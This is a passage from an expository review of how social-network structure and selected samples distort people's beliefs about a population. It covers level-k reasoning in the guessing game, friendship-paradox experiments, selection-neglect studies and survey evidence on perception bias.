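Correction helps less, or not at all, when depth is low. It changes nothing for a level-1 player, who thinks that everyone is at level 0, because dividing 100 per cent by any number and rescaling gives 100 per cent again. A level-3 player who corrects, knowing that nobody else does, guesses 23.6 instead of 20.6 and misses by 2.0 instead of 1.0, because the player's overconfidence was partly offsetting the distortion from the network. Correction helps from level 4 up. A level-4 player, for example, misses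 by 0.7 instead of 3.3.

A player needs a value for $p$ to make any correction, and can't get it from the sample. A sample from a population with $\tau = 1.5$ seen at $p = 0.5$ is identical to one from a population with $\tau = 3$ seen at $p = 1$, since only the ratio $\tau/p$ matters. The player needs outside information, such as how often people of different depths meet or what the whole population is like. Any percentage error in $p$ produces the same percentage error in the corrected mean. In the first population, a very deep player who thinks that $p$ is 0.6 will arrive at a corrected mean of 1.8, which is 20 per cent too high.

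The sample must also contain every type. A player who has never met a level-0 player will conclude that there are none, because dividing a count of zero still gives zero. Even when a rare type does appear, a small change in its count can shift the estimate a lot. At $p = 0.5$, a level-7 player's correction counts each level-0 contact 64 times as heavily as each level-6 contact. Suppose the player has twenty shallower contacts, with 1, 3, 5, 5, 3, 2 and 1 at levels 0 to 6. The corrected share of level 0 is 22 per cent, which is right. If one of the level-4 contacts had been at level 0 instead, the estimate would be 36 per cent. If the single level-0 contact had been at level 4, it would be 0. The chance of having no level-0 contact among twenty is about one in three.

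The player must also think to correct the sample. Someone can have all the information needed to do so and still take the sample at face value.

### What correction achieves when other people respond

Correction also affects other people's choices. In the doctoral dissertation *The Formation and Persistence of Perceptions*, whose models are joint work with Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen, Busch (2021) divides people into naive and sophisticated types. Both types see the same biased sample and know the same facts about how it arose. Naive people treat the sample as representative, while sophisticated people use those facts to correct for its bias.

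One of the models is about the friendship paradox. Suppose that 40 per cent of people have six ties and 60 per cent have four. People with six ties then make up half of everyone's neighbours on average, because 0.4 × 6 equals 0.6 × 4. A sophisticated person applies Feld's correction, dividing each observed share by the number of ties that goes with it:

$$\frac{0.5/6}{0.5/6 + 0.5/4} = 0.4.$$

People then choose how active to be, and their choices are strategic complements, meaning that each person wants to be more active when others are. In Busch's example, the average activity that people expect of others is 0.417 if everyone is sophisticated and 0.5 if everyone is naive. The friendship paradox has no effect on behaviour only if everyone is sophisticated and has a very large number of ties.

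In a mixed population, sophisticated people also raise their activity. They are right to, even though they understand the bias in their sample, because other people's mistakes raise the true average. If everyone else is naive, those with four ties choose 0.417 and those with six choose 0.583, which makes the true average 0.483. A lone sophisticated person should expect that average, not the 0.417 that would hold in a sophisticated population.

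The corrected estimate, which Busch describes as unbiased, is unbiased only for large samples. A person with a single neighbour estimates the share of well-connected people at either 0 or 100 per cent, and correction changes neither figure. The average estimate among such people is 50 per cent, the same as for naive people. With two neighbours the average corrected estimate is 45 per cent, with four it is about 42, and it approaches the true 40 only as the number of neighbours grows.

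In a second model, about other kinds of selected sample, sophistication changes behaviour much less when people have few observations. People decide whether to go to a bar during a pandemic. They differ in how much they would enjoy it, and the risk rises with the share of others who go. Bar-goers are twice as likely as those who stay at home to appear in people's samples. If everyone knew the true share, 72 per cent would go. With unlimited samples, 72 per cent go if all are sophisticated and 64 per cent if all are naive. With two observations each, 52 per cent of sophisticated people and 51 per cent of naive ones go, and with one observation 41 per cent go in either case.

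Bjerre-Nielsen and Busch (2022), in *Statistical inference in social networks*, treat the uncertainty of small samples as a source of misperception separate from the bias of the friendship paradox. This uncertainty can be the larger source. In one of Busch's calculations, people with two or six ties who all correct their samples expect more activity from others than people with unlimited ties who never correct. One reason is that expected activity rises at an increasing rate with the estimated share of popular people, so overestimates raise it more than underestimates lower it.

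### Would feedback teach it?

A player might notice the need for correction when a prediction fails. At $p = 0.5$ the level-7 player expects an average guess of 24.1, but the actual average is 32.3. In a group of eight, the player might attribute the gap to chance, since the average varies between groups with a standard deviation of about 6. In a large group, or over many groups, that explanation would be hard to accept.

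The player can tell from the gap that something is wrong, but not what. The true explanation is that people reason less deeply than the player's contacts do. But the player could instead keep the same belief about depth and decide that people who guess at random pick high numbers, averaging 67 rather than 50. Every other level's guess would then rise in proportion, and the expected average would be 32.3. Either explanation leads the player to guess 21.6 next time, which is correct if nobody else changes, so the player can learn the right guess without learning anything about the network. The player would learn more from a full list of guesses, which would show that a third of the group chose 33.3, when the player expected only 15 per cent to.

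A level-2 player also sees an average of 32.3 but expected 37.5, and so has reason to think that people reason *more* deeply than expected. A level-3 player expected 30.9 and would hardly notice the difference.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept from game theory, everyone makes the best choice given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs, which may still be false. Pin and Rozzi (2026), in *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure*, credit the idea to Fudenberg and Levine and to Battigalli and others, and give an example. In their model, a person's payoff depends only on their own effort, and the best effort equals the person's true return to effort. Some people misjudge that return and also wrongly believe that matching their peers raises their payoff.

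Suppose that the true return is 10, and that a person thinks it is 8, gives equal weight to that figure and to conformity, and has peers whose average effort is 12. The person chooses an effort of 10, halfway between, and so does the best thing possible. The false theory also predicts payoffs correctly. With a true maximum payoff of 100, a person who believes that the maximum is 104 will expect

$$104 - \tfrac12(x-8)^2 - \tfrac12(x-12)^2 = 100 - (x-10)^2$$

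from any effort $x$, which is exactly what they get. So even experimenting with different efforts wouldn't reveal the mistake. It would come to light only if the peers changed. If their average effort rose to 14, the person would expect 11 to be the best choice, and it would not be.

Ebrahimi and colleagues leave open whether players would infer $p$ from their payoffs or stay trapped in self-confirming beliefs. In the guessing game, the answer depends on what players see. If they never learn the average, as in a game played once for a prize that somebody else wins, any belief can survive. If they do learn it, the average contradicts the level-7 player's original belief at $p = 0.5$, but a belief with the wrong depth can still be self-confirming if it includes a matching mistake about random guessers. The people in Frick and colleagues' model are in a similar position as long as they see only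 what their contacts invest.

Pin and Rozzi's example suggests that a change of surroundings should teach people more than staying in one place. *The friendship paradox* tested this. For the middle ten of thirty rounds, half the subjects moved to a position in the network with a different number of ties. Among those who saw only their neighbours' choices, the movers' choices were 1.15 above the best response to a corrected estimate before the move, 0.88 above it in the new position and 0.98 above it after they went back. These changes are small enough to be due to chance. The subjects had a map of the network throughout, so it probably did not occur to them that their neighbours were unrepresentative.

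### Correct reasoning with too little to see

Awareness of sampling doesn't guarantee an accurate picture either. In *Network Beliefs and Behavior with Peer Effects*, players know how likely each possible network is, but not which one they are in. They learn about it only from their own position, updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence.

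For example, suppose that a large network is equally likely to be sparse, with an average of two ties per person, or dense, with an average of six, and that ties form at random. A person with two ties should be 86 per cent sure that the network is sparse, and expect an average of 2.6 ties. A person with six should be 93 per cent sure that it is dense, and expect an average of 5.7. Both have reasoned correctly, but one of their estimates is far from the true average. In a game of strategic complements, the difference between them grows because people with many ties also expect their neighbours to believe that the network is dense, and to be more active as a result.

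If Bayesian players start from the right probabilities, their overestimates and underestimates balance out over all the networks that might have occurred. Under the representativeness assumption, by contrast, the level-7 player at $p = 0.5$ overestimates depth every time.

Correct reasoning also fails when a homophilous network hides all the evidence. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (Aybas and Jackson, 2026) models people choosing between a safe option, such as a minimum-wage job, and a risky one, such as university, whose benefit nobody knows in advance. They belong to one of two groups, which face different costs of taking the risky option, and learn from friends in the previous generation. They know how their friends' choices depend on the true benefit, and use Bayes' rule to interpret those choices.

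If people with similar costs have all chosen the safe option, their friends learn nothing about the other one, and the next generation may choose the safe option too. Aybas and Jackson call this sample herding. Nobody in the group has misread their sample. It simply contains no one who tried the risky option and whose result would be informative. (Some people have no cost and take the risky option whatever its benefit, so their success tells others nothing.)

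The effect of homophily depends on how many friends people have. If each friend has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to one's own group, a person with two friends has a 19 per cent chance of knowing anybody in the other group, compared with 65 per cent for a person with ten friends and 96 per cent for a person with thirty. Aybas and Jackson find that homophily hampers learning in sparse networks but improves it in dense enough ones. Once enough people in both groups have tried the risky option, a friend with similar costs is a better guide than a friend with different ones. Homophily can then help people who understand how their network selects what they see, though it misleads those who assume their neighbours are representative of the population.

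## Laboratory tests of the error

A player may guess low in the guessing game either because they reason many steps ahead or because they reason only a few steps but expect others to reason deeply, as the people they know do. To test the Connected Minds model, an experimenter has to distinguish differences in how deeply players reason from differences in what they can see.

### Depth or a distorted view

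Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that guesses alone can't separate the two. Beliefs in a Poisson population depend only on the ratio $\tau/p$, so they expect populations with the same ratio to be hard to tell apart. They simulated the guesses of 1,000 players in each of three populations and calculated how well every combination of $\tau$ and $p$ on a grid explained those guesses. They report that the best combinations lay along a curve of roughly constant $\tau/p$, which they call a "Ridge of Indeterminacy".

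Their argument is right about what players at each level guess, but it leaves out how many players are at each level. For example, the ratio $\tau/p$ is 3 both in the population used so far, with $\tau = 1.5$ and $p = 0.5$, and in a deeper population that sees clearly, with $\tau = 3$ and $p = 1$.

| Level | Guess in both populations | Share at $\tau = 1.5$, $p = 0.5$ | Share at $\tau = 3$, $p = 1$ |
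|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (on average) | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33% | 15% |
| 2 | 25.0 | 25% | 22% |
| 3 | 20.6 | 13% | 22% |
| 4 | 18.2 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 and above | 15.9 to 17.0 | 2% | 18% |
| Average guess | | 32.3 | 23.8 |

A few hundred guesses from each population are enough to tell them apart. Their averages differ by more than eight points, and a third of the shallower population guesses 33.3, compared with a seventh of the deeper one.

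It isn't clear why the simulation showed a ridge. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't give the formula they used to score the combinations or the amount of random error they allowed in each guess. They would get such a ridge if they scored each guess by its distance from the nearest level's predicted guess and ignored how many people the model puts at that level.

$\tau$ and $p$ can be confused, but much less severely than the ridge implies. A researcher who has only the average guess of 32.3 and assumes full transparency, as the standard cognitive hierarchy does, would estimate $\tau$ at about 1.65. This overestimates the mean depth by 10 per cent, whereas the ridge implies an estimate of 3, twice the true value.

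Ebrahimi and colleagues also describe the confusion inconsistently. They set out to show that a "smart but isolated" population, with high $\tau$ and low $p$, looks like a less sophisticated but well-connected one. But the ratio $\tau/p$ is 6 for the first population, with $\tau = 3$ and $p = 0.5$, and 1.5 for the second, with $\tau = 1.5$ and $p = 1$. A less sophisticated, isolated population can share a ratio with a smart, well-connected one, which is how they describe the confusion when they discuss the results. Elsewhere they warn that researchers who assume full transparency may mistake the effect of a network for a cognitive deficit. But opacity lowers guesses, so these researchers would instead overestimate how deeply people reason.

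### Global feedback, then local feedback

As a remedy, Ebrahimi and colleagues propose that the same subjects play the guessing game in two blocks, seeing the histogram of everyone's guesses after each round of the first block and only their neighbours' guesses in the second. The researcher fits a standard cognitive hierarchy to each block and estimates the transparency as

$$p = \frac{\tau \text{ fitted to the global block}}{\tau \text{ fitted to the local block}}.$$

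The formula relies on the ridge. If the first block gives the true $\tau$ and the second gives $\tau/p$, dividing the first by the second gives $p$. But in the population with $\tau = 1.5$ and $p = 0.5$, the average guess in the second block gives an estimate of 1.65 instead of 3, so the ratio is about 0.9. The researcher would conclude that the network was almost transparent, when it halves visibility with every step down the hierarchy. Fitting each guess individually could bring the estimate closer to 3, but only if the researcher assumed that players carry out their level's calculation to within a point or two.

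The order of the blocks is another problem, because average guesses fall when the same people play repeatedly and the local block always comes second. If practice alone lowered the average from 33.5 to 29.8, the fitted $\tau$ would rise from 1.5 to 2, and the formula would give $p = 0.75$ even if the network had no effect. Having half the subjects start with the local block would help, as would using a separate group for each block.

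Even then, the guessing game is poorly suited to this purpose. Lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.5 moves the average in this population by only 1.2 points, while individual guesses have a standard deviation of about 17, mostly because level-0 players choose at random. An experiment with separate groups would need about 1,800 players in each for that difference to be twice its standard error. Ebrahimi and colleagues report no experiment with human subjects, so the evidence on how people handle a biased view comes from other games.

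### Twenty people with a map

Jackson, who had worked out how the friendship paradox should raise activity, tested the prediction with four colleagues in *The friendship paradox*. Their game makes the best choice easy to calculate for anyone who knows the average. Each of 20 subjects in a network chooses a number $x_i$ between 0 and 30 and earns

$$30 - \left| x_i - \tfrac12\left(\bar x_{-i} + \theta_i\right)\right|, \qquad \theta_i = 10(d_i - 1).$$

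Here $\bar x_{-i}$ is the average choice of the other 19 and $d_i$ is the subject's number of ties, from one to four. The reference value $\theta_i$ is therefore 0, 10, 20 or 30. The best choice is halfway between the others' average and the reference value, and the subject loses one point for each unit their choice is away from it.

Subjects with more ties have reason to choose higher numbers, as in Jackson's theory, but here the experimenters built that incentive directly into the payoffs.

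The experiment used two networks. The sparser one has the same mix of ties as the earlier example of twenty people. The reference values average 10, so if everyone responds to the true average $M$, then $M = (M + 10)/2$, which gives $M = 10$. If everyone takes their neighbours as typical, the average rises to 12.6. In the denser network, which has seven more ties, the corresponding averages are 17.0 and 19.6.

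The experimenters ran 16 sessions of 20 people. In half of the sessions, subjects saw at the start of each round what their neighbours had chosen in the previous round, and in the other half they saw what all 19 others had chosen. Everyone had the map, the payoff rules and on-screen calculators that worked out an average and the resulting payoff, so arithmetic was not much of an obstacle. The 30 rounds formed three blocks of ten, and the changes of position came in the middle block.

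The table shows average choices in the last block, when subjects had most experience, between the two theoretical predictions. It combines both networks.

| Ties | Prediction if everyone corrects | Full information | Local information | Prediction if everyone takes neighbours as typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 13.4 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 16.9 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
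| 4 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 23.6 | 24.8 |

Subjects who saw only their neighbours chose higher numbers, however many ties they had. The same was true in the two earlier blocks and in each network separately. The gap in the last block was between 1.5 and 1.8 points, about three fifths of what the theory predicts if everyone assumes their neighbours are typical.

Small deviations can add up to part of that shortfall. In the last block, subjects with local information chose on average 0.24 less than the best response to their neighbours. If everyone does this, each subject sees lower choices and reduces their own by half of the difference, and so on, until the average is 0.48 lower. The average shortfall from the prediction is about 0.8.

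How strong is the statistical evidence? People in a session influence one another, so there are only eight independent groups with each kind of information. The experimenters compared the groups at each number of ties in each block, which makes twelve comparisons, using one-tailed tests because they had registered the direction of the effect in advance. Six of the twelve reach the 5 per cent level and five more the 10 per cent level. No single comparison would be convincing on its own, but all twelve go in the predicted direction. (They aren't twelve independent pieces of evidence, since the same people appear in all three blocks.)

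### Who sees whom

People with the same number of ties should all choose the same number if they have full information and play correctly, but different numbers if they respond to their neighbours, because their neighbours differ. The standard deviation of choices among people with equal numbers of ties was larger under local information than under full information, except among people with four ties in the first block, for whom it was slightly smaller. In the last block it was 3.3 under local information and 1.6 under full information for people with one tie, 3.7 and 1.3 for two ties, 2.5 and 0.9 for three, and 1.7 and 1.3 for four.

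Differences between neighbourhoods explain only part of this variation. If everyone in the sparser network had chosen the best response to their neighbours, the choices of the eight people with one tie would have had a standard deviation of about 1.8. The observed figure in the last block was 3.75, compared with 2.0 under full information. Presumably some people tried to correct for their position and others didn't, or seeing only one neighbour made people less sure what to do.

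To see what subjects were responding to, the experimenters calculated three benchmarks for every choice. The neighbour benchmark is the best response to the average of the subject's neighbours in the previous round. The population benchmark is the best response to the average of all 19 others. The corrected benchmark uses only what a subject with local information could see. It assumes that each unseen person chose the same as those of the subject's neighbours who had as many ties as that person, and extrapolates linearly where the subject had no such neighbour. The table gives the average distance between choices and each benchmark in the first block.

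| Information | Neighbour benchmark | Population benchmark | Corrected benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | −0.12 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| Full | −1.28 | 0.03 | −0.08 |

Subjects with local information chose, on average, almost exactly the neighbour benchmark, which was about a point above the corrected benchmark. Subjects with full information chose the population benchmark on average. Because the best choice changes by only half as much as the expected average of the others, a choice 1.09 too high corresponds to an estimate of that average about 2.2 too high.

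On average, subjects' choices moved closer to both the neighbour benchmark and the corrected benchmark, each by about 0.03 per round. The experimenters suggest that some subjects gradually learned to correct while others came to follow their neighbours more precisely. But subjects who merely became less erratic would also move closer to both benchmarks, which are only about a point apart. The results of the cognitive reflection test have the same weakness. Each extra correct answer went with choices 0.26 closer to the corrected benchmark, which the experimenters take as a sign that reflective people partly overcome the bias. But it also went with choices 0.22 closer to the neighbour benchmark, though only the 0.26 is statistically distinguishable from zero.

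Subjects with more ties came closer to both benchmarks under local information, by 0.2 to 0.3 points per tie. The number of ties made no difference under full information, where it doesn't affect what people see.

### What the mistake cost

Subjects lost one point for each point between their choice and the best one. In the last block, those with full information earned 29.1 out of 30 on average, and those with local information earned 27.7. The second group therefore missed the best choice by 2.3 points on average, more than twice the average upward error of about 1. The rest of the loss comes from some people choosing too high and others too low.

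In this game, unlike in Jackson's theory, nobody gains from other people's activity, so no benefit offsets the loss when everyone does too much. If everyone chose correctly, everyone would earn the maximum.

The cost to any individual was small, however. The experimenters paid for one randomly chosen round at two euros for every three points, so the gap of 1.5 points was worth about a euro, out of average earnings of €29.34. The instructions also describe no report on earnings between rounds. If a subject with one tie saw a neighbour choose 18, took this as the average and chose 9, then learning that the round had earned 27.5 would have told them that the best choice was either 6.5 or 11.5, and so that the others' average was 13 or 23, not 18. Subjects never had this evidence. They did see new neighbours when they or others moved, but their error didn't change much. Those who stayed put throughout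 were 0.80 above the corrected benchmark in the first block, 0.91 above it in the second and 0.93 above it in the third. The finding that experience didn't help therefore shows that people don't learn from a change of neighbours, but leaves open whether they would learn from their results.

### Nine people with a map

The same team had earlier run a smaller experiment with 216 subjects in networks of nine. In each network, three people had four ties each, including ties to the other two, and the remaining six had one tie each, to one of those three. The best choice followed the same rule as in the larger experiment, with reference values of 0 and 30. If everyone responds to the true average, people with one tie should choose 5.3 and people with four should choose 19.4. If everyone assumes their neighbours are typical, they should choose 12 and 24 respectively.

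| Subjects saw | Payoffs depended on | Average choice, one tie | Average choice, four ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Everyone | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| Neighbours | Everyone | 7.6 | 21.0 |
| Neighbours, with no map and no knowledge of others' payoffs | Everyone | 7.1 | 22.6 |
| Neighbours | Neighbours only | 9.6 | 21.1 |

Here the bias was small. Subjects who saw only their neighbours chose slightly higher numbers than those who saw everyone, and the differences could easily be due to chance. When the experimenters hid the map and other people's payoffs, the difference became significant for subjects with four ties, who chose 22.6 instead of 20.7, but not for those with one.

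In the last row, where it is right to respond to neighbours alone, people with one tie chose 9.6, significantly more than the 7.6 they chose when everybody counted. They evidently understood that their neighbour was unusual and made some allowance for it. Even subjects without the map seem to have done so. Those with one tie saw a neighbour choosing about 22 and should have chosen about 11 if they thought that neighbour typical, but they chose 7.1 on average. This is hard to reconcile with the representativeness assumption, though a person may distrust a sample of one without knowing anything about networks.

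The experimenters conclude that the friendship paradox affects behaviour most in large, irregular networks, where it is harder to see how one's neighbours differ from everyone else. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. In the smaller one, payoffs fell more gradually as choices moved away from the best one, and subjects played 60 rounds and changed neighbours ten times. An experiment that varied only the size or the regularity of the network would show whether the conclusion is right.

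### What the network experiments leave open

Both experiments concern the number of ties. They don't vary strategic depth, and subjects need little of it because they can see what others have just chosen and respond, which players in the Connected Minds model can't do. A test of the model would have to measure subjects' depth in other games first, then compare the choices of people placed next to others of similar depth with those of people placed at random. Finding that people treat popular neighbours as typical doesn't show what such a test would find. The experimenters also fixed the networks, so homophily, the reason that Ebrahimi and colleagues give for the distortion, plays no part.

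The experimenters also inferred subjects' beliefs about the average from their choices instead of asking, since the question might have prompted subjects to think about whether their neighbours were typical. Someone who thinks the population resembles their neighbours will choose the neighbour benchmark, but so will someone who has formed no view of the population and just uses the numbers on the screen. The difference doesn't affect the size of the error in this game, but it matters for what might correct it.

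### Not thinking of what is missing

Economists have studied this question without networks, by giving people samples selected in other ways. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked whether people who take a selected sample at face value don't think about what is missing, or think about it but can't work out how to correct for it.

His subjects estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. If they guessed "above", the computer then showed them all the remaining numbers over 100, and added lower ones only if needed to make up three. Subjects knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin. Correcting for it is simple, because any number missing after a guess of "above" must be 50, 70 or 90, and so can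 be counted as 70, their average.

In one task, subjects saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two more numbers missing. The best estimate is 110, which counts each missing number as 70, while the visible numbers average 130. The median estimate was 110 in a control group of 38, where the computer showed a 70 in place of each missing number, and 120 in the group of 74 that had to think of the missing numbers for themselves. Over all eight tasks, the two groups differed by 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the statistical method, on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (ignoring the missing numbers).

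The figure of about a half is an average over subjects who behaved differently. In Enke's main group and two variants of it, just over half of the subjects answered consistently enough for him to identify a rule, and 87 per cent of these either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers completely. The subjects without an identifiable rule were erratic, with an average between the two. If people in networks behave similarly, a model in which everyone is partly naive may predict the average fairly well but misdescribe almost everybody. Frick and colleagues' version, in which some people neglect assortativity and others know the truth, would describe them better.

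Enke then varied the task to find out why people ignore the missing numbers. In one variant the computer chose at random which numbers to show, so the sample had no bias to correct. Subjects saw four of eight numbers and estimated the average of all eight. The best estimate counts each missing number as 100, but many subjects still just averaged the four they could see, and the range of behaviour was much the same as before. Difficulty with selection can't explain this, so these subjects were overlooking the missing numbers.

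In another variant he made the visible numbers harder to average while keeping the correction equally easy. After a first guess of "above", any missing number had to be a 70. Some subjects saw four numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114, and others saw 130 four times. Neglect was lower by 0.2 to 0.3 on the same scale when the visible numbers were simple, and also when there were only two numbers in total. People who are busy with the arithmetic seem less likely to consider the numbers they can't see. This fits the difference between the networks of nine and of twenty, because the map of the larger network is much harder to keep track of.

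Enke also added an on-screen hint reminding subjects of the numbers they weren't seeing. It cut neglect by about half, though it didn't tell anyone how to make the correction. Many people could therefore make the correction once they noticed it was needed, but the neglect that remained shows that noticing isn't always enough.

### Does experience help?

Enke had one group of 75 subjects do six extra tasks before the main ones. After each pair of extra tasks, they learned the true averages and what their estimates would have earned. Their neglect in the main tasks was no lower than that of subjects without feedback. This makes it less likely that reports on earnings would have corrected the errors of subjects in the twenty-person networks, although six tasks are not many.

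Each of the 134 subjects in *Endogenous sample selection* (Esponda and Vespa, 2018) played 100 rounds. In each round, they recommended either a risky project, which paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad, or a safe project, whose payoff varied between 1.25 and 4.75 and was known in advance. Two computers also made recommendations, and the majority decided. Subjects found out whether the risky project was good only if the majority picked it.

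Risky projects were good a quarter of the time. For 68 of the subjects, the computers voted at random, so the risky projects that went ahead were a fair sample. For the other 66, the computers always recommended good risky projects but recommended bad ones only a third of the time. This made good projects much more likely to go ahead, and 56 per cent of the risky projects whose outcomes subjects saw were good.

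A subject can allow for this simply by always voting for the safe project. The subject's vote matters only when the computers disagree, and since both computers always recommend the risky project when it is good, they disagree only when it is bad. The subject can discover this by looking back at the rounds in which their own vote decided the result and the risky project went ahead, because the project was bad in every one of them.

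Someone who takes the visible outcomes at face value does the opposite. Suppose that a subject votes for the risky project whenever the safe one pays less than $x$. With the payoffs of the safe project spread evenly between 1 and 5, the share of good projects among those that go ahead is $3/(3+x)$. A person who doesn't mind risk votes for the risky project as long as its expected payoff is higher than the safe one, so the cut-off settles where

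$$1 + 4\cdot\frac{3}{3+x} = x,$$

which gives $x = 3$. At that cut-off, half of the visible projects are good. The right cut-off is 1. When the computers vote at random, it is 2 for such a person.

Compared with random votes, informed votes should therefore make people more cautious if they understand the selection and less cautious if they don't. About four fifths of the subjects had stopped changing their cut-off by the last ten rounds, and their average cut-off was 1.90 with random votes and 2.29 with informed ones. *Supplement to "Endogenous sample selection"* (2018) gives averages of 1.88 and 2.26 for all the subjects. Almost nobody settled on the correct cut-off of 1, and only three subjects in the informed group could explain the right strategy afterwards.

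Unlike the network experimenters, Esponda and Vespa asked subjects about their beliefs. At the end, subjects who had faced informed computers put the chance that a risky project was good at 48 per cent on average, much closer to the 56 per cent in the sample they had seen than to the true 26 per cent in their rounds. For the rounds in which their own vote decided the outcome, they said 45 per cent, but the true figure was zero. They therefore held a false belief formed from the sample, and weren't merely acting on the most readily available number.

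Subjects did better than pure neglect would predict, however. Their cut-off rose by about 0.4, compared with a predicted rise of about 1 for people who take the outcomes at face value. Esponda and Vespa attribute this to how people react when they are responsible for a result. After seeing a bad project go ahead, subjects lowered their cut-off by 0.09 if their vote had decided the matter and by 0.02 if it hadn't. Esponda and Vespa estimate that the typical subject gave decisive rounds four to five times as much weight as other rounds. Since the decisive rounds are also the informative ones, people partly corrected the bias without understanding it. Members of a social network have no obvious equivalent of a decisive vote, because nothing shows them which neighbours are most representative.

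The incentive to choose the best strategy was again small, since a subject with the face-value cut-off earned 94 per cent of what that strategy would have paid. But the incentives were much the same when the computers voted at random, and in that case subjects came close to the best choice.

*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel 2024) reports a later experiment in which subjects made investment decisions after learning from the outcomes of other people's investments. Subjects showed strong selection neglect, which was more severe when the other people were more sophisticated and milder when people's information was more closely related. Sophistication probably worsened the neglect because skilled investors reject more bad projects, so the failures that might have warned an observer never happen. Better reasoners can therefore make the visible record more misleading for everyone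 who learns from it, even if they make no mistakes themselves.

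## How much real misperception the network explains

Outside the laboratory, people judge the population from the news, half-remembered polls and guesswork as well as from their contacts, so their errors may not come from their network. To separate the network's effect from other causes, researchers have compared what people believe about the population with what their contacts show them.

### Circles and countries

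In spring 2018, researchers asked 300 people in Germany, South Korea and the United States about traits such as smoking, giving to charity and attending worship. Respondents said whether they had each trait, how common it was among the adults they had met face to face at least twice that year, and how common it was in their country. National surveys supplied the true figures.

The team measured error as a ratio:

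$$\text{perception bias} = \frac{\text{perceived share of the minority}}{\text{true share of the minority}}.$$

Bias here is a group's estimated share of the population divided by its true share, so a value of 1 is accurate. This ratio makes errors about small groups look large. Someone who estimates a 5 per cent group at 15 per cent has a bias of 3, while someone who estimates a 40 per cent group at 50 per cent has a bias of 1.25, though both are off by ten percentage points.

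The team used respondents' descriptions of their circles to work out how homophilous each circle was, on a scale from 0 (ties only to people who differ) to 1 (ties only to people who are alike), with 0.5 meaning no preference. Above 0.5, people with the minority trait overestimated the minority's size and everyone else underestimated it, which is the false consensus effect. Below 0.5, the effect was much weaker and sometimes reversed. In all three countries, people overestimated small minorities most.

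Psychologists call this kind of explanation social sampling. In this account, people answer a question about the country by thinking of people they know, and their errors come from who those people are. The representativeness assumption is its simplest form. Social sampling is appealing because it doesn't rely on wishful thinking or vanity, and it can explain why people overestimate their own group in some cases and underestimate it in others.

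The answers agreed only partly with the team's network model, in which newcomers prefer to form ties with well-connected members and with members like themselves. People often overestimated small minorities even where the model predicts an underestimate, which the team suggests is due to random error. Nobody can estimate a group of 5 per cent at less than zero, so errors about its size are mostly upwards. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't involve the network.

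The survey also has a weakness that more respondents would not fix, because the same person supplied both figures. Smokers who exaggerate how many people smoke will probably do so for both their friends and their country. They would then appear to have unusually many friends who smoke and a matching error about the population, even if their friends were typical.

The team also took six recorded networks and calculated what their members would believe if they judged only from their contacts. The networks ranged from sex workers and their clients in Brazil, where every tie joins the two groups, to citations between physics papers in two subfields, which mostly stay within a subfield. With a single homophily value for both groups, the model reproduced the samples in most of the networks. It failed for women on the programming site GitHub, who are 5.6 per cent of the members and more homophilous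 than the men, until the team gave each group its own value. Nobody asked the members of these networks what they believed, so the calculation shows only how biased their samples are.

To test whether people would estimate better if they asked their contacts what they see, the team averaged each person's view with those of their neighbours in simulated networks where the minority was a fifth of the population. Estimates improved slightly where ties mostly crossed between groups, but not where people mostly knew others like themselves. The table uses the population of 300, with its two-thirds majority, to show why, and to show that the gain fades gradually as ties within groups become more common. It gives the majority's share as people would perceive it, first from their own contacts and then after giving equal weight to their neighbours' average view.

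| Chance of a tie with one's own side, relative to the other | Majority member, alone | Majority member, pooled | Minority member, alone | Minority member, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 57.5% | 80% | 68% |
| Twice | 80% | 77% | 50% | 57.5% |
| Eight times | 94% | 92% | 20% | 27% |

With mild homophily, asking others still cuts the minority's error from 17 points to 9. With strong homophily, asking helps less because the people someone could ask have nearly the same sample as they do.

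### What Twitter users could see

Online networks record who follows whom, so researchers can measure the samples without relying on anyone's memory. Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019) did this with Twitter data from 2014 in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*. They started with 100 people who had discussed California ballot measures, added accounts those people followed, and ended up with 5,599 users for whom they knew every followed account. For each of 1,153 popular hashtags, they compared the share of all people who had used it with the share who had used it among the accounts the average user followed.

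Of these hashtags, 865 looked more common than they were. About 3.1 per cent of people had used #ferguson, a hashtag about the protests over a police shooting in Missouri, but on average, 12.1 per cent of the accounts a user followed had used it. Other hashtags, including #oscars, looked rarer than they were.

As with other traits, a hashtag looked more common if its users had many followers, and even more common if those followers followed few other accounts. Users of #oscars, by contrast, tended to have relatively few followers, and those followers tended to follow many other accounts.

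These measurements come from samples of a politically engaged part of one platform. They count the accounts a person followed, whether or not the person read the posts, and Alipourfard and colleagues didn't ask anyone how popular they thought a hashtag was.

They did show that biased samples can be useful to a pollster. Suppose that 2 per cent of people have used a hashtag and a pollster asks 25 people whether they have. In six polls out of ten, all 25 will say no. If the pollster instead asks 25 people what share of the accounts they follow have used it, the answers cover far more people. In simulated polls on 500 hashtags, the indirect question usually gave the smaller error, especially when the pollster was more likely to pick respondents who followed many accounts. The answers were still biased, but in such a small poll the bias mattered less than chance. The simulation assumed that respondents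 would report the share correctly.

### A policy that two thirds support

Americans' misperception of public support for climate policy is harder to explain by network structure, because nearly everyone underestimates that support. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 American adults in 2021 to estimate public support for several policies. In polls, 67 per cent supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, but the mean estimate was 37 per cent. For building wind and solar power on public land, the figures were 80 and 43 per cent.

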